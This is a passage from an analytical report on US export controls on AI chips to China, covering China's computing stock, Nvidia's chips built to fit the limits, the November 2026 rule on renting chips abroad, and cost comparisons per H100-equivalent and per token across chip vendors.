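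Two checks support the general scale. A companion article worked backwards from the computing that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk says its writers compared results only after finishing. The second check is a reader's comment citing a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. The commenter doesn't specify whether these are 16-bit or 8-bit operations. The total equals about 1.6 million H100e if they are 16-bit, close to the 1.8 million located in China, but only 800,000 if they are 8-bit.

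The delay in communicating with distant data centres is an unconvincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so a delay of a fraction of a second in instructions from China would hardly matter. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are probably a greater obstacle.

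The computing capacity that Chinese companies rent could now shrink faster than the stock of chips inside China. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If the operators succeed, Chinese companies may lose access to those chips, even if the chips stay in the same buildings.

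## Reading export controls and national policies in the sales record

Each new US limit on AI chips for China since 2022 has changed what Chinese companies bought, usually within a few months. At first they bought slower chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. Later they relied more on Chinese chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Since mid-2025, US rules have explained less of the sales record, because Beijing has discouraged purchases that Washington was willing to allow.

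| Start of US rule | What it limits | What Chinese companies used instead |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips with both high performance and fast links to other chips | Nvidia A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones | Nvidia H20 and L20, Huawei Ascend 910B |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately | Stockpiled and smuggled memory |
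| April 2025 | The H20 and chips with similar bandwidth | Chinese, smuggled and rented chips |
| January 2026 | Eases the limits: case-by-case licences for chips up to about the H200's level | Mostly Chinese chips, with few H200s delivered |
| November 2026 | Large-scale rental of chips to Chinese companies anywhere | Too early to tell |

### Nvidia's chips for China

The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if its performance, calculated in much the same way as TPP, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 only just met both thresholds, with a performance of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, left the 8-bit arithmetic unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was an H100 with the same change.

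Slow links matter mainly when many chips train one model together, and engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The controls also had little visible effect on Nvidia's revenue. In November 2023 the company told investors that China and the other restricted countries had consistently provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue in recent quarters.

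The October 2023 revision dropped the condition about links, so the A800 and H800 no longer qualified for sale. It controlled every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead, it also introduced a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP below 4,800 escaped the new limits in any of three cases:

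- Its TPP was below 1,600.
- Its TPP was below 2,400 and its performance density was below 3.2.
- Its performance density was below 1.6.

Nvidia responded with three chips, each just inside one of these limits. After the US government tightened the rules again in April 2025, Nvidia designed another chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

| Chip for China | Specification nearest the limit | Value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
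| A800 and H800 | Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 400 | 600 |
| H20 | TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.14 | 3.2 |
| L2 | TPP | 1,544 | 1,600 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,398 (reported) | 1,400 |

The Federal Register lists 17 November 2023 as the revision's effective date, but the US government told Nvidia in October to apply it immediately. In the next quarter, China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell to a mid-single-digit percentage. Data-centre revenue from China fell from about $3 billion or more to roughly $1 billion, while total data-centre revenue grew by more than 25%.

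H20 sales began in February 2024 and restored much of the lost revenue. The 2023 limits restricted arithmetic but not memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than an H100. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the April 2025 ban. They provided only about 225,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly half of the computing power that Chinese companies had legally imported by early 2026. Most of the other half probably came from A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold for only about a year.

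Annual revenue obscures this loss of computing power. According to Nvidia's annual reports, sales billed to China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $10.3 billion the next year and $17.1 billion the year after, while their share of company revenue fell from 21% to 17% and then 13%. These figures include gaming chips. The controls could appear to have failed or worked, depending on whether one looks only at the dollars or only at the share.

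### From memory controls to the H20 ban

The December 2024 controls applied to a component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), instead of a finished chip. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the memory stack. A stack of HBM2E, already an old type by then, moves about 460 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres, so its bandwidth is about 4.2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The limit therefore covered essentially all HBM in production. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that BIS also extended its authority over products made outside the United States, which let it control Korean memory.

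According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, some of the restrictions did not apply until 31 December. The delay gave Samsung time to add to China's HBM stockpile. The rule also did not treat HBM inside a finished processor as HBM, so China could still import it in the H20. The controls therefore caused no immediate fall in AI chip sales.

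In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, or any other chip with similar memory or link bandwidth, to China. The limits that other chipmakers received at the time included 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, well below the H20's 4,000. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion and wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

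The L20's memory bandwidth is only 864 gigabytes per second, so the new limits did not affect it. IDC's count for early 2026 includes roughly half a million Nvidia chips that were neither H200s nor known smuggled chips, and continued L20 sales could explain some of them.

The US government reversed the H20 decision that summer and began granting licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, about 1% of what it had sold in the quarter of the ban. By then, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

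### The January 2026 opening for the H200

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some of the chips it had blocked. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS probably set the TPP limit with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200 is far above that limit, at about 36,000.

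Nvidia could not simply design another chip for these limits. The new policy covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Applicants must also meet several other conditions:

- The computing power sent to China in a given model must not exceed 50% of what the vendor has shipped to US customers in that model since its launch.
- Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
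- An independent laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- Chinese buyers must screen their own cloud customers, and applicants must name any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

If US customers had received a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could export up to 500,000 to China. The cap grows with American sales, so it would rarely limit exports of a chip that sells well in the United States.

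The policy also treated the same buyer differently depending on where the chips would go. A Chinese company could apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but BIS still presumed refusal for one in Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that sales to Chinese companies abroad had required a licence since November 2023. A Chinese company could avoid the requirement by renting chips from a non-Chinese owner.

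BIS approved licences for some 880,000 chips under the January rule, but only about 40,000 H200s seem to have reached mainland China. ABC News reports that by the time the US government allowed the sales, Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Renting chips abroad was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that providing computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an official opinion in 2009 that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS kept most of that position but created a large exception on 19 November 2026. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule creating the exception, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence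 Technology* (2026).

The main requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies worldwide. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau will review applications case by case.

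"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number allowed without a licence:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the 12 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |

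The limit is low. With servers and networking, 758 H100s draw only about 1.1 megawatts, and 222 B300s fill just over three of Nvidia's standard racks. A company couldn't easily avoid the limit by dividing its chips among buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share work. Without a licence, Chinese companies would have to spread the estimated 1.03 million H100e they used abroad in early 2026 over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres to rent it.

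The requirement also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre in Japan bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which posts or products to show users. That exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, but it makes compliance hard to monitor because the same chips can switch from running a recommender to training a language model.

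A separate requirement covers all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. If BIS published totals from the reports, estimates of where chips are would improve greatly.

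The third change concerns chip factories, which can't always tell what a customer's die is for. Huawei had obtained TSMC dies through another company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging plants to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. For example, they can show that the US government has approved the designer, or have a trusted plant confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

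The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption if the designer or its parent company is in a country that needs a licence. Garcia Herrero (2026) summarises the effect more bluntly in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writing that TSMC and Samsung need a licence to make chips designed in China or the four Southeast Asian countries. The change could hurt smaller Chinese designers more than Huawei if they still use foreign factories, because Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC.

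Several deadlines follow:

- 19 December 2026: a 30-day allowance ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way.
- 31 December 2026: chip designers must apply for approval under the factory rules, a date set by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026).
- 19 January 2027: public comments on the November rule close.
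- 17 February 2027: data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence to continue, or face possible export restrictions.

Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier rentals "contestable", so data-centre owners cannot be sure that the 90-day period protects them from penalties for past business.

### Early effects in Southeast Asia

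Shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The next day, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres should comply with the new US restrictions on AI chips, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports.

On 24 November the US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. Malaysia responded by advising all its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve them (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). This could affect chips already running, since Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary reportedly operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

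Evidence about future construction is still anecdotal. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a property consultant in Johor who expects projects that depend on Chinese customers to struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity "may not happen". But the manager also said that operators had reserved more electricity than they were sure to need, so some of that capacity may never have been realistic.

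Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. The true share is unknown because some tenants are unidentified, and it would be 63% if all of those were Chinese. Both figures cover data centres of all kinds, so they do not directly measure the Chinese share of AI chips.

China could lose a lot of computing power. Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented foreign chips provide 23% of China's computing power in 2026, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about 37%. If Southeast Asia supplies two-thirds of China's overseas rentals, as Garcia Herrero reports, about 690,000 H100e of ChinaTalk's total would be there. If Chinese companies lost all of that, the loss would equal almost four-fifths of the computing power in Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

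A second American policy could soon make changes in Malaysia's chip imports harder to explain. President Trump said on 20 November that "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" but gave no details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The research firm Kenanga estimates that moving American projects home could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, as reported in Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). A fall in Malaysian chip imports in 2027 could therefore come from the loss of Chinese tenants or from American companies building elsewhere. Garcia Herrero recommends watching cancelled leases and licence decisions, which would help to separate the two causes.

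An export control may barely reduce Nvidia's chip sales, because Nvidia still has more demand than it can meet and could sell the same chips to American companies. The main effect would then appear in data on who owns and uses the chips, not in Nvidia's revenue.

### China's restrictions and subsidies

China has its own restrictions on buying foreign chips. The *Financial Times* reported that in September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which US rules allowed. Reuters reported two months later that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any already installed. Private companies have more freedom, but they need approval to import Nvidia chips that comply with US rules.

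Subsidies go to both buyers and manufacturers of Chinese chips. Local governments in provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025. This helps offset the cost of those chips' higher power consumption. For manufacturers, China set up a third national semiconductor investment fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Subsidies can raise sales without any improvement in the chips, so a rising Chinese market share isn't necessarily evidence that customers prefer Chinese chips.

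Beijing requires approval for chip imports rather than banning them completely, partly because it has to balance self-sufficiency against the needs of developers, who still cannot get enough domestic chips. Officials can loosen or tighten these approvals as Huawei's output changes. A sale now needs an American licence and then Chinese approval, so a fall in Nvidia's sales could result from either government's decision.

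In October 2026, China's commerce ministry also proposed to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

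The draft could affect where Chinese companies use chips, although it does not restrict chip imports. A Chinese developer that wants to run a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre might need Beijing's permission to send the model there, and the data centre needs Washington's permission to serve the developer. Chinese companies could then rent fewer chips abroad, even where US licences are available.

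The outcome may also depend on trade talks, and the current truce ends on 10 January 2027. Beijing has called the November rule "economic coercion". Garcia Herrero says China's main source of leverage is its dominance in critical minerals, especially rare earths.

### State-backed purchases elsewhere

Nvidia attributed about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", which implies sales of roughly $29 billion. Governments bought only part of this directly. South Korea's agreement with Nvidia in October 2025 covered more than 260,000 chips, of which about 50,000 were for government-backed computing projects. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver accounted for the rest. India subsidises the rental of more than 38,000 chips that private companies provide. A count by owner would assign those chips to the companies, although public money helped create the demand for them.

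US licences also determine how fast some state-backed buyers can grow. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In November the US government authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. If both bought the full amount, they would add about 160,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world total at the end of 2025.

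The European Union has announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Like the Korean and Emirati figures, this number is a target that may take years to reach. Researchers should count these chips only when there is evidence of delivery, and should check that they have not already counted them under a cloud company that will run the site.

### Did the controls create China's chip industry or hold it back?

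Nvidia argues that the controls gave its Chinese rivals a protected market. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia was "competing just fine" before the controls, and that Chinese competitors have since become "giants". This is plausible, because a company that can't buy an H100 has a strong reason to buy an Ascend, adapt its software and report faults to Huawei. That gives Huawei revenue and experience it might not otherwise have had. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument.

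China began building up its chip industry years before the US chip controls, which weakens the claim that the controls created it. Beijing set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014. A year later, its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the chip controls. The United States had begun restricting Huawei a few months before the launch, but the company must have started designing the chip well before that. The chip controls may still have made these efforts more urgent and given them more customers.

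Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese companies still cannot make nearly enough chips, largely because they lack memory. According to Squire Patton Boggs, one stated purpose of the December 2024 rules was to impair the development of China's semiconductor industry. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is about 4% of Nvidia's, measured by computing power. Much of Huawei's growth up to 2025 came from TSMC dies and Korean high-bandwidth memory, so it is poor evidence that the controls made China self-sufficient.

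Both sides can be partly right because they often have different controls in mind. Limits on Nvidia's exports remove a competitor, which helps Huawei find customers. Limits on memory, manufacturing equipment and foreign factories reduce what Huawei can make. If the United States had blocked only finished chips, Huawei could have used TSMC's factories and Korean memory to supply a protected market, and would probably be much larger today. If it had blocked only memory and equipment, Huawei would have faced a shortage of parts and full competition from Nvidia.

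Sales figures are a poor way to separate these effects. Huawei sells nearly every AI chip it can make, so its sales mostly reflect its supply of parts and reveal little about how many more customers the controls created. In 2024, for instance, Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China and Huawei still sold hundreds of thousands of Ascends. Removing the H20 could not quickly increase Huawei's output, although the prospect of more orders may have encouraged it to invest.

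Cambricon's sales of data-centre chips rose more than fourfold in 2025, the year the United States banned the H20. This looks like better evidence for Nvidia's argument, but the ban is not the only possible cause. Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips that year, and one customer's decision could explain much of the increase, since about 80% of Cambricon's 2024 sales apparently went to ByteDance.

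The starting date causes a similar problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and demand for AI chips then rose worldwide. Chinese designers would probably have sold more chips in 2023 and 2024 even without the controls. Anyone who simply compares sales before and after October 2022 would mistake that growth for an effect of the controls.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated effect of export controls depends on what would have happened without them. Nvidia supplied about two-thirds of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, or about 13 million. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.9 million H100e of foreign-designed chips in early 2026, including smuggled and rented ones. The table compares this figure with what they would have had if Nvidia had sold them a constant share of its output.

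| China's share of Nvidia's output without controls | H100e | Difference from the estimated 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 million | 1.4 million more |
| 20% | 2.6 million | 700,000 more |
| 15% | 2.0 million | About the same |
| 10% | 1.3 million | 600,000 fewer |

The controls deprived Chinese companies of a great deal of computing power if, without them, China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have stayed at the 20% to 25% reported in 2023. If the share would have fallen to 15% anyway, the loss up to that point was almost nothing. Such a fall is possible, since American hyperscalers increased their spending very quickly and Beijing might have favoured domestic chips even without the controls. But Chinese companies were also short of chips and would probably have bought many more if they could, so a sizeable loss seems more likely than none. They also lost more in quality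 than in quantity, because smuggled and rented chips are less secure sources of supply.

This calculation covers only the computing power available to Chinese companies. Controls could reduce that computing power and still strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Investment decisions and purchasing records from before and after each rule would be better evidence about the chipmakers than sales totals. Purchases made when Chinese companies could choose freely between the H200 and the Ascend 950 would be especially informative, but none exist because Washington blocked the H200 until December 2025 and Beijing has restricted it since.

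## Comparing what chips cost for the computing they deliver

A cheap chip can still be an expensive way to buy computing power. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 costs about a third as much as an Nvidia H100 but has only a quarter of its peak speed. A fair comparison requires dividing each chip's price by its computing power, in H100 equivalents (H100e), and separately by its memory bandwidth. It should also account for what the price leaves out, mainly electricity, networking and software quality.

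Google's and Amazon's latest custom chips offer the cheapest computing power on paper, at $4,000 to $6,000 per H100e, compared with about $17,000 for Nvidia's B300. The gap between Google and Nvidia is much smaller in tests of running costs. Chinese chips appear to cost more per H100e than the B300, but Huawei's prices are too uncertain to rank it with confidence.

### Computing power and memory bandwidth per dollar

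The two basic calculations are:

price per H100e = price of one chip ÷ H100e per chip

price per unit of bandwidth = price of one chip ÷ memory bandwidth in terabytes per second

The table uses price, speed and power estimates that Epoch AI made in January 2026, plus its later figures for Cambricon and for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Most of the bandwidth figures come from SemiAnalysis. The B200 and B300 rows use the speed of the chips in Nvidia's racks, which is about 10% higher than that of the standalone versions.

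| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e | Price per terabyte per second | Chip power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 | – | 410 W |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 | – | 410 W |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 | – | 740 W |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 | $2,400 | 570 W |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 | $3,400 | 550 W |
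| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 | $4,600 | 470 W |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 | $5,400 | 550 W |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 | $7,500 | 700 W |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 | $6,300 | 910 W |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | $8,500 | 0.26 | $33,000 | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $20,000 (assumed) | 0.51 | $40,000 | $5,000 | – |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 | $3,000 | 2,700 W |

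Google's TPU v7 probably costs less than Nvidia's B300 for the same computing power, even allowing for errors in the price estimates. Epoch AI's price ranges work out to $4,200 to $6,300 per H100e for the TPU v7 and $15,000 to $19,400 for the B300.

The B200 costs about 50% more than an H100 but over $10,000 less per H100e. The B300 is slightly worse value than the B200 on this measure because the extra money buys more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, while H100e measures only 8-bit performance.

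Huawei's 950DT is much more competitive on price when chips are compared by memory bandwidth instead of computing power. At $20,000, it costs 2.3 times as much per H100e as the B300 but slightly less per terabyte per second. Epoch AI, which assumes a B300 price of roughly $40,000, calls the two chips tied on bandwidth per dollar but finds that the B300 delivers 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar. The 950DT is therefore reasonable value for generating text, where memory is usually the limit, but poor value for reading long prompts.

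The H20 has the most expensive computing power in the table but some of the cheapest bandwidth, so it made sense mainly for running models.

The custom chips need only modest memory bandwidth to keep their price advantage over the B300. To match the B300's price per unit of bandwidth, a TPU v7 would need 2.2 terabytes per second, about two-thirds of what an H100 has. A Trainium2 would need about 0.74 terabytes per second, which two stacks of older HBM2E memory could supply.

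### What makes a supplier low-cost

Google's and Amazon's figures are what they pay their suppliers, and no other company can buy at those prices. Nvidia's figure is what its customers pay, including its gross margin of about 75%.

Production costs are much closer than prices. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or $2,500 per H100e. A TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000, or $2,200 per H100e. Most of Google's advantage therefore comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin. Nvidia could sell the B200 for about $13,000, matching the $5,100 per H100e that Google pays, and still receive twice its production cost. It has little reason to do so while customers want more chips than it can supply.

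Outside customers pay more than Google for TPUs. Anthropic's first order implies a price of $25,000 per TPU v7, or $10,700 per H100e. That price probably covers complete systems, so it should be compared with the price of Nvidia's racks. HSBC estimates that a rack of 72 B300s costs $3 million, or $16,500 per H100e, and Apple reportedly paid up to $22,000 per H100e. On these figures, Anthropic saved between a third and a half on hardware, while Google saves about 70% on the chip alone.

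Which supplier is cheapest can therefore depend on the buyer. Google and Amazon are clearly the cheapest source for their own data centres. The TPU still looks cheap on paper for an outside buyer, but its advantage is smaller. Other companies can still only rent Trainium.

### Electricity and networking

A data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, so the electricity cost of one H100e is roughly:

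chip power per H100e × 2 × hours of use × electricity price

At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run a chip at full power for five years would cost about $2,900 for a TPU v7, $3,900 for a B300, $5,200 for a Trainium2 and $6,400 for an Ascend 910C. These are upper estimates, since chips don't always run at full power. For the Trainium2, the electricity would cost nearly as much as the chip.

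Cheap electricity would not make the 910C competitive at $20,000 per chip. Some Chinese provinces have offered to halve the electricity bill, which would save about $3,200 per H100e. Even with free electricity, the 910C would cost $26,000 per H100e, compared with about $21,000 for a B300 and its electricity.

Networking adds to the cost of weak chips, because an operator needs more chips, and more links between them, to do the same work. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system uses 14 optical transceivers for each 910C, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025). They estimate that Nvidia's B200 rack delivers 2.6 times as much computing power per watt. The gap is only 1.9 times when counting just the power used by the chips, so the links probably explain part of the difference. They also point to China's abundant power, which makes this inefficiency easier to tolerate there than in the United States.

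### How reliable the Chinese prices are

Huawei's prices are the least reliable figures in the table. A price of $20,000 for both the 910C and the 950DT is hard to reconcile with the roughly $12 billion Huawei reportedly expects from all its AI chips in 2026.

Dividing the $12 billion by Huawei's estimated output of 880,000 H100e gives only $13,600 per H100e. That is less than the B300's $17,000, but slightly more than the B300's $12,600 when its 4-bit speed is counted. Huawei may charge less or deliver fewer chips than Epoch AI assumes, or the revenue figure may leave out chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud. Huawei's price could plausibly be anywhere from about $14,000 to $40,000 per H100e. A 950DT would match the B300's $17,000 per H100e if it sold for about $8,600.

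Cambricon's price is more certain because the company reports its revenue and unit sales. The main uncertainty is the chip's speed. If the faster of its reported specifications is correct, the price falls from $33,000 to about $24,000 per H100e, which is still well above the B300's.

Cambricon's average price rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, from about 46,600 to 58,800 yuan. Epoch AI suggests that ByteDance, almost its only customer in 2024, had negotiated a steep discount. In 2025 Cambricon gained several other large buyers, and the US ban on the H20 removed a major competitor. The average price Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's H100 and H200 fell from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. The available evidence therefore doesn't point to a Chinese price war.

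Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300, so its price matters less to them than it might appear from the table. The last Nvidia chip they bought in large numbers was the H20. Per unit, computing power cost a third as much on the 910C as on the H20, but bandwidth cost twice as much.

### Rental prices in 2026

Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips, and rents can be far higher than the cost of ownership. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that owning and running a B200 in one of Nvidia's racks costs $1.84 an hour, including the data centre and electricity, compared with $2.36 for a B300.

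The cloud marketplace Spheron listed a B200 at $9.36 an hour on 7 July 2026, or about $5.35 for spot capacity, which a provider can usually withdraw at short notice. These are one company's list prices, and large customers normally negotiate discounts. But Google's agreement to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month works out even higher:

$920 million ÷ (110,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = about $11.50 per GPU-hour

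The payment may cover some services besides the chips, but it is five to six times the estimated cost of ownership. Scarcity therefore seems to affect rents much more than hardware costs do. Google was paying this price even though its own chips are the cheapest in the table, which suggests that it couldn't get enough of them.

### What it costs to run a model

The best way to account for differences in software and memory is to run the same model on different chips and divide each chip's hourly cost by its output. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5 397B, an open Chinese model. It used 8-bit arithmetic on every chip and based the TPU's hourly cost on an outside buyer's cost of ownership.

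| Cost per million tokens | TPU v7 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| At a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

At 100 tokens per second, the TPU is 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300. Based on chip prices alone, the savings would be about 65% and 70%. The TPU does better when users can accept slower answers. At 20 tokens per second, it produces 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. At a response time of around 30 seconds, however, the B200 is cheaper.

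Google's hourly cost for a TPU is lower than an outside buyer's. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, which raises the TPU's best result against the B200 from 50% to 77% more tokens per dollar. The ratio of these results implies that an outside buyer's cost is about $1.21 per chip-hour. This gap is much smaller than the gap between the two chip prices, because both companies also pay for servers, networks, buildings and electricity.

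The test conditions favoured the TPU in some ways. Google chose the model, and its engineers spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for it. The TPU v7 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic directly, and Nvidia's chips keep the lead when they use it, though with some loss of quality. Ibarra and colleagues also compared the TPU with Nvidia's B300 racks, which used separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. The racks delivered about 30% more per dollar at moderate response times, even when the comparison used Google's own lower cost for the TPU. Google uses the same technique internally but had not yet optimised it for outside customers.

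The TPU's advantage will also vary with the model. The v7 does its matrix arithmetic on a grid 256 units wide, and a model whose attention calculations are only 64 wide can use at most a quarter of it. Nvidia's chips work on smaller blocks and lose little speed on such a model.

An earlier test produced almost the opposite ranking. AIgazine reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, used rental prices to compare the cost of running Llama 3.3 70B. A million tokens cost $1.06 on the H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on the TPU v6e. The v6e has the lowest price per H100e in the table, so a low cost to Google doesn't guarantee a low cost to customers who rent the chip. The results don't separate the effect of Google's rental price from that of its software.

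AMD's chips also offer better value by their specifications than in many tests. The MI355X costs about a quarter less per H100e than the B200. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions by AI agents on both companies' chips. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X and B200 performed about equally per dollar in one comparison until 21 August, when improved software put the B200 ahead. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, that model costs 138% more to run on the MI355X than on the B200.

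Software made an even larger difference on GLM 5.3, another Chinese model. In one high-speed test, Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips would have been cheaper even if AMD's had been free, because operators would still have to pay for power and data-centre space. But with AMD's own software, AMD's chips beat Nvidia's B300 racks over part of the range. Quilici and colleagues believe most AI laboratories do not want to use that software because it lacks many features.

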